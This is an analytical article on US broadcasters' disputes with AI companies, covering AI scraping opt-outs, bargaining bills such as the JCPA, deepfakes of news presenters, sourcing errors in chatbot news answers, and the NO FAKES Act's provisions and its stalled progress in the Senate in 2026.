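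Coffey also wanted the government to stop companies from making a site's search ranking depend on whether it lets AI use its work. Lynch said publishers could keep out of AI search answers only by leaving search. Tobitt pointed out that Google and Bing had explained how to opt out without losing search listings. The disagreement partly reflects different products. LeGeyt acknowledged that Google had by then separated the controls for its chatbot, Bard, from those for search. But Lynch wrote that Condé Nast's articles could still turn up in answers even though it blocked Google's AI training bot, because Google's consumer products blended search with generated text.

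Opting out also works only if the bot's operator cooperates. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid, but Coffey noted that nothing required scrapers to obey it or to identify themselves accurately. In June 2026 New York's legislature passed a bill to stop bots from disguising their identities when they visit stations' websites, according to Coats (2026), in *Empire State OKs Legislation Protecting Radio, TV From AI Bots*. If enacted, the bill would help a station find out who was copying its stories, but it would not settle whether they owed the station anything.

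### When newspapers tried to stop radio news

Jarvis reminded the subcommittee that broadcasters had once been the newcomers. In 1933 newspaper publishers pressed broadcasters into the Biltmore Agreement by threatening to stop printing programme listings. By Jarvis's account, the agreement limited radio to two news updates a day, without advertising, and made stations buy their news from the newspapers' wire services. It also barred commentators from discussing an event until twelve hours after it happened. Publishers accused radio of stealing their content and audience, and warned that democracy was in danger.

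This is awkward for NAB, whose members now say similar things about AI. Jarvis added that journalists still read one another's work and reuse the facts, and that radio and television news could not function otherwise. The precedent is strongest against charging for AI summaries that use only facts. It is weaker against charging for near-copies like the one from Parkersburg, because a 1930s newsreader who read a newspaper article aloud word for word would have taken its wording as well as its facts.

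### The JCPA

Rival companies that agree on a price risk breaking antitrust law. The JCPA would have given many news publishers and broadcasters a temporary exemption so they could negotiate jointly with the biggest platforms, with arbitration if talks failed. LeGeyt supported the bill and argued that generative AI had made the underlying problem worse.

Jarvis based his objection on Canada, which in 2023 passed a law requiring Google and Facebook to negotiate payment for news. Google agreed to pay publishers about $75 million. Meta, which owns Facebook, took down news links instead. Jarvis said Facebook lost no traffic while publishers lost up to a third of theirs, and concluded that the links had been worth more to the publishers than to Meta.

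Coffey instead said that Meta had cut off news during dangerous wildfires to protect its profits, and that Canadians did use Facebook for news. Both accounts can be true, but Jarvis's is more damaging to the bill's supporters. If Facebook can drop news without losing traffic, stations have little to bargain with, no matter how many negotiate together. Jarvis's account is also hard to reconcile with the broadcasters' estimate that their stories in Facebook's News Feed were worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

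Lynch preferred the example of Australia, where he said a similar law had brought in $140 million a year for journalism. Facebook removed news there too in 2021, but restored it the following week. But less than two months after the hearing, Meta announced that it would not renew its Australian deals.

AI companies might be in a weaker position than Facebook was. A social network can fill its feed with family photographs, but a chatbot needs a news report to answer a question about last night's council meeting. However, the JCPA applied only to platforms with at least 50 million American users whose owners were worth more than $550 billion or had a billion users a month. Google and Meta were large enough, but OpenAI was not in January 2024.

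The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in 2023 by 14 votes to 7. The full Senate never voted on it, although some trade reports say that it passed there, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Public Knowledge had opposed it, partly because it doubted that the bill would put more reporters to work. It preferred tax credits for businesses that advertise with local news outlets and for outlets that hire. A hiring credit would at least address the doubt about whether licence fees would lead to hiring, since an owner could claim it only by employing someone.

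## Do deepfakes and missing sources erode trust in broadcasters?

Most of LeGeyt's complaint about trust would remain even if AI companies paid for every story they used. "All our local personalities have is the trust of their audiences", he told Hawley, in an answer that Barrett Media quoted. He described threats from faked presenters, from AI answers that leave out a station's name or mix its reporting with unchecked material, and from fake footage that newsrooms have to screen out.

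A viewer who is fooled by a deepfake of a presenter might well think less of the real one. It is less clear why a chatbot answer that names no source would hurt a station's reputation, since nothing in it identifies the station. Viewers never see footage that a newsroom rejects.

### Faked presenters

LeGeyt's worst example was the doctored clip of two anchors, which the station had to sue a platform to remove. He wrote in November 2023 that the owner's earlier takedown notices had cited the platforms' rules on hate speech as well as the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which copyright owners use to demand that platforms remove infringing copies. LeGeyt named neither the station nor the platform, and he did not say how many people saw the clip or believed it. The case is good evidence that a forgery can be expensive to remove, but it provides little evidence about whether the anchors lost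 anyone's trust.

Copyright helped the owner because the forger had reused the station's footage. It does not protect a face or voice, so a presenter whose voice someone clones from scratch may have no copyright claim. This matters for LeGeyt's other example, Univision journalist Jorge Ramos. LeGeyt said people had repeatedly used AI to manipulate Ramos's voice and image in advertisements, including ones for "shadowy financial services" and sexual enhancement products.

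The Forbes reporter Levine had documented the practice in more detail in October 2023. Krishna Sahay, who posted on TikTok and YouTube, had made fake news segments featuring more than a dozen prominent presenters. One segment, with Margaret Brennan of CBS's Face the Nation, got more than 300,000 likes on TikTok. The most popular video the programme itself posted that day got 7,000 likes.

Likes don't show how many viewers were deceived, though. In Sahay's segments, presenters appeared to interview him while he joked about school shootings, and many viewers presumably knew it was a tasteless prank. Alex Mahadevan, who runs the media literacy project MediaWise, told Poynter that he would bet most people sharing deepfakes did it for laughs. Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, was more worried. He told Levine that viewers often know and trust the presenters, and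 that even presenters they don't know benefit from the familiar look of a news programme.

The Ramos case is probably LeGeyt's best example of harm, because a fake advertisement, unlike a prank, only works if people believe it. But the first victims are the people who buy the product, and LeGeyt offered no evidence that they blamed Univision.

### The videos a network could not use

LeGeyt testified that one network could not use nine in ten of its videos of the October 2023 attacks on Israel, but he didn't say how many of those involved AI. A video can also be unusable because it is too graphic, too blurred, a duplicate, or years-old footage presented as new.

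Mahadevan told Poynter the same month that he worried more about "cheapfakes", such as old images presented as current or real clips with false captions. One example he gave from the same war was real footage of the CNN correspondent Clarissa Ward taking cover from rockets, with fake audio added. The 2023 figure can't show how much of the work AI caused. AI video has improved greatly since then, so a network that repeated the exercise today might find far more of it.

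Checking footage also gives stations something to broadcast. LeGeyt listed a CBS unit that investigates misinformation and deepfakes, fact-checking segments that Hearst makes for its stations, and a verification team at the broadcaster TEGNA whose reports come from all 48 of its newsrooms. These efforts cost money, but they also advertise a station's reliability.

Mahadevan also mentioned that a politician caught on a real recording can dismiss it as a deepfake, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend". LeGeyt's written testimony leaves out this danger, which could hurt a station even if it checked the recording perfectly.

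### Missing names and wrong names

In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, published figures on how often AI answers leave out their sources, which LeGeyt did not have when he testified. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found that 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31 per cent had serious sourcing problems, including missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, and 20 per cent had major inaccuracies. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers.

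These journalists worked for organisations that have disputes with AI companies, and few worked at anything like a local American station. They tested products from mid-2025, so the error rates are probably out of date. But the study supports LeGeyt's claim that poor sourcing was common.

Whether poor sourcing lowers trust depends on the kind. The BBC's audience research, published alongside the study, found that people blamed news providers as well as AI developers for mistakes in AI answers. If so, a chatbot that garbles a story does more damage to a station's reputation when it names the station as its source. LeGeyt complained mainly about missing names. A station that gets no credit loses a chance to build trust and perhaps a visit to its website, but it should worry more about answers that name the wrong source or attach its name to errors.

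LeGeyt mentioned one technical response, an open-source tool called Verify that Fox had just launched. Fox's stations could use it to register their content and license it to AI platforms, and consumers could use it to check whether something they found online was authentic. Such a tool can confirm that a clip came from Fox, but it can't make a chatbot summarise the clip correctly.

### How trusted are local stations?

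The argument assumes that audiences place unusual trust in stations. LeGeyt told senators that studies show local broadcast stations are the most trusted source of news, but his citations are weak support. The title of the Knight Foundation article he cited is about local news in general, which includes newspapers. His link to a 2019 Pew Research Center page leads to a passage on the most *popular* providers of local news. His remaining citation is to polls that NAB itself ran with the firm Morning Consult in 2017 and 2018.

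More recent polling supports a weaker version of the claim. In a Pew survey from autumn 2025, 70 per cent of American adults had at least some trust in information from local news organisations, compared with 56 per cent for national ones and 37 per cent for social media. Pew again grouped stations with newspapers and websites. Trust in local news had fallen from 82 per cent in 2016, but the survey can't show whether AI contributed.

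LeGeyt's other statistics measured anxiety about misinformation. Nearly 70 per cent of Americans said they had come across fake news on social media, and only 37 per cent expected the 2024 election to be honest and open. Neither figure measures trust in broadcasters, and a person who has stopped believing social media might watch the local news instead.

### Do fakes drive viewers away or towards the news?

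LeGeyt warned that AI fakes would undermine trust in stations, but he also wrote that as misinformation thrives online, stations become "an even more critical source of trusted news". Both can be true if people trust every source less but trust stations more relative to other sources, and some experimental evidence supports this.

In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed about 2,000 people in Britain a deepfake of Barack Obama. Some saw edited versions that did not reveal that it was fake, while others saw the full video, which did. The deceptive versions did not fool significantly more people, but they left more people unsure what to believe, and that uncertainty was associated with lower trust in news on social media. The experiment did not measure trust in television stations.

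Campante, Durante, Hagemeister and colleagues studied a question closer to LeGeyt's in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025). They worked with Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large German newspaper, to show a random group of its readers how hard it is to tell AI-generated images from real ones. Those readers then trusted news less, including news from Süddeutsche Zeitung. But they also visited the newspaper's digital content 2.5 per cent more in the following days, and slightly more of them were still subscribers after five months.

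So LeGeyt may be right about trust but wrong about what it means for stations. The German result is a limited guide, because the effects were small, the readers had already chosen a serious newspaper, and the researchers reminded them of fake images in general rather than showing them a forged video of the newspaper's own editor. A station whose anchor appears in a forged racist clip could fare worse, particularly in a small town where people watch because of the anchor.

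### What the NO FAKES Act would do

LeGeyt favored the NO FAKES Act as a remedy for faked presenters. The bill would give people a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. It was only a draft in January 2024, and he called the senators' discussions of it "an important first step".

The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), from Senators Chris Coons (D-Delaware) and Marsha Blackburn (R-Tennessee), is a much more detailed version. It would let every individual decide who may use a "digital replica" of them, meaning a highly realistic, readily identifiable computer-generated version of their voice or appearance. The definition includes a real recording if someone has materially altered the fundamental character of what the person did in it. That seems to cover the two anchors, whose real conversation someone tampered with.

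A presenter who found a fake online would go through a procedure much like the DMCA's:

1. The presenter, or someone acting for them, sends the platform a notice that identifies the clip and states in good faith that it is an unauthorised replica and that none of the bill's exclusions apply.
2. To avoid liability, the platform removes the clip as soon as is feasible. Sites that mainly host users' uploads must also block later uploads of the same file, which they recognise by its digital fingerprint.
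3. The person who posted the clip can send a counter-notice, with a signature that a notary has witnessed.
4. The platform may then restore the clip, after at least 14 days, unless the claimant sues.

An individual who knowingly posted an unauthorised replica would owe at least $5,000 for each work. A platform would owe at least $25,000 if it had made a good-faith effort to follow the rules, and up to $750,000 if it had not. Labelling the replica as AI-generated would not be a defence.

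The station in LeGeyt's example had already tried takedown notices, and if a platform ignored a notice under the bill, the victim would still have to sue. The bill would strengthen the victim's case, because the claim would no longer depend on who owned the footage, and the penalties could be large. But the right would belong to the anchors, and although record companies with exclusive contracts could sue on behalf of their artists, the bill has no similar provision for stations. To bring its own case, a station would need a written licence from the anchor, which could last no more than ten years unless a union agreement governed it.

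The bill would also do little to hold AI developers accountable, as LeGeyt had wanted in November 2023. It covers products whose main purpose is to make unauthorised replicas of specific people, or that are marketed for that purpose. A general video generator would usually be exempt, even if someone used it to fake an anchor. The bill also does not address uncredited stories or war footage that shows no identifiable person.

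### Protection for presenters, freedom for newsrooms

In his answer to Hawley, LeGeyt did not go as far as endorsing a ban on deepfakes. Barrett Media reported that he told senators to "be mindful of" uses in "the expressive context". A comedian's impression, a documentary reconstruction and a fraudulent advertisement can all use the same software.

Broadcasters also need to show deepfakes to report on them. Under a simple ban, a station could not air the faked clip of its own anchors to warn viewers about it. The bill therefore excludes replicas in genuine news, public affairs and sports programmes, as long as the replica is the subject of the report or materially relevant to it. It also excludes replicas used in documentaries, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. None of these exclusions applies to sexually explicit replicas.

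In June 2026, broadcasters' associations from all 50 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico backed the NO FAKES Act, according to NAB's *Broadcasters Associations Representing all 50 States, D.C. and Puerto Rico* (2026). Winslow's *Broadcasters Back NO FAKES Act* quotes their letter to congressional leaders, which praised the bill's protection for "the most trusted broadcast news anchors" and its exclusions for news and satire.

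The exclusions would protect a station in court, but a platform would usually decide first whether to remove the station's report. Suppose a station reports on a fake video of a politician, and the politician sends YouTube a notice about the report. YouTube could leave the report up and risk a penalty, or remove it and wait for the counter-notice. If YouTube removed it, the station would wait at least two weeks to get it back, and by then the story would be old.

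### The free-speech objections

Critics think platforms would remove a great deal of lawful speech for the same reason. Mullin (2026), in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*, gave the case of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which urged the Senate Judiciary Committee not to advance the bill as it stood. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, set out the argument at length:

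- The exclusions form a closed list, while the First Amendment protects speech that fits none of them.
- Satire and commentary must be "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest", which invites anyone a clip embarrasses to argue that it is neither. Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, told the committee that an AI advertisement attacking a Vermont congresswoman "was not satire".
- Platforms would receive too many notices to judge each one. Studies of the DMCA have put the share of false or improper notices anywhere from 5 to 70 per cent.
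- A court clerk, with no judge involved, could order a platform to identify an anonymous poster.

The Cato Institute overstates the bill's reach in places. It says building a tool capable of making a replica would become illegal, but the text exempts general-purpose tools. It also describes broad filters for existing and future copies, but the text requires platforms to look only for later uploads that match a fingerprint. That limit weakens the protection for victims, because a forger could change the clip slightly and post it again.

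The objection about over-removal is harder to answer. The bill sets a penalty of at least $25,000 for a knowingly false notice, which includes one whose sender didn't consider the exclusions in good faith. But a platform could still lose far more by keeping up one user's joke than by removing it. FIRE, a free-speech group, opposed an earlier version of the bill, arguing that existing law can already punish AI-generated speech that amounts to fraud or defamation. Existing law would cover the Ramos advertisements fairly well, but only if someone could find the people who made them.

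### From draft to Senate floor

The sponsors answered that existing remedies work mainly for the famous. At a May 2025 hearing, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), Klobuchar said that the actor Jamie Lee Curtis had appealed publicly to Mark Zuckerberg before Meta took down a fake advertisement. She said most people don't have that kind of influence. Coons said the bill should protect everyone and pointed out that YouTube came to support it after negotiations.

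Senators circulated the draft in 2023 and introduced versions in 2024 and 2025. Coons introduced the latest version on 20 May 2026, according to Radio & Television Business Report's *Judiciary Committee OKs ‘NO FAKES Act’* (2026). Its cosponsors include Blumenthal, who chaired LeGeyt's hearing, and Hirono, who questioned him there.

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026. Blackburn's office called the vote unanimous, but Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported that several senators had reservations about the bill's effect on free speech. They included Padilla, though he thought the text had improved substantially, and the Republicans Mike Lee, Eric Schmitt and Ted Cruz. NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the bill would give platforms a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful content. TikTok supported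 it, as did SAG-AFTRA, a union that represents broadcasters as well as actors.

On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Cruz did. He questioned whether the bill might cover satire from sites like The Onion, or AI images and videos of the kind President Trump shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and was aimed at scams that would clearly be illegal offline. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

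A 2023 clip shows why the two sides find this hard to settle. Levine reported that Trump shared a deepfake in which the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper appeared to say, in crude terms, that Trump was beating the network. Trump's supporters could call it an obvious joke at CNN's expense, while Cooper could call it the kind of forgery of a journalist's words that broadcasters want the law to stop. A court would have to decide whether it was satire "consistent with the public interest", and a platform would have to guess in advance what the court would decide.

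Cruz offered to work with Blackburn on changes to the bill. Its voice and likeness protections were still stalled on 8 October, according to *First Amendment Concerns Delay Radio's AI Deepfake Shield* (Coats, 2026). The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.
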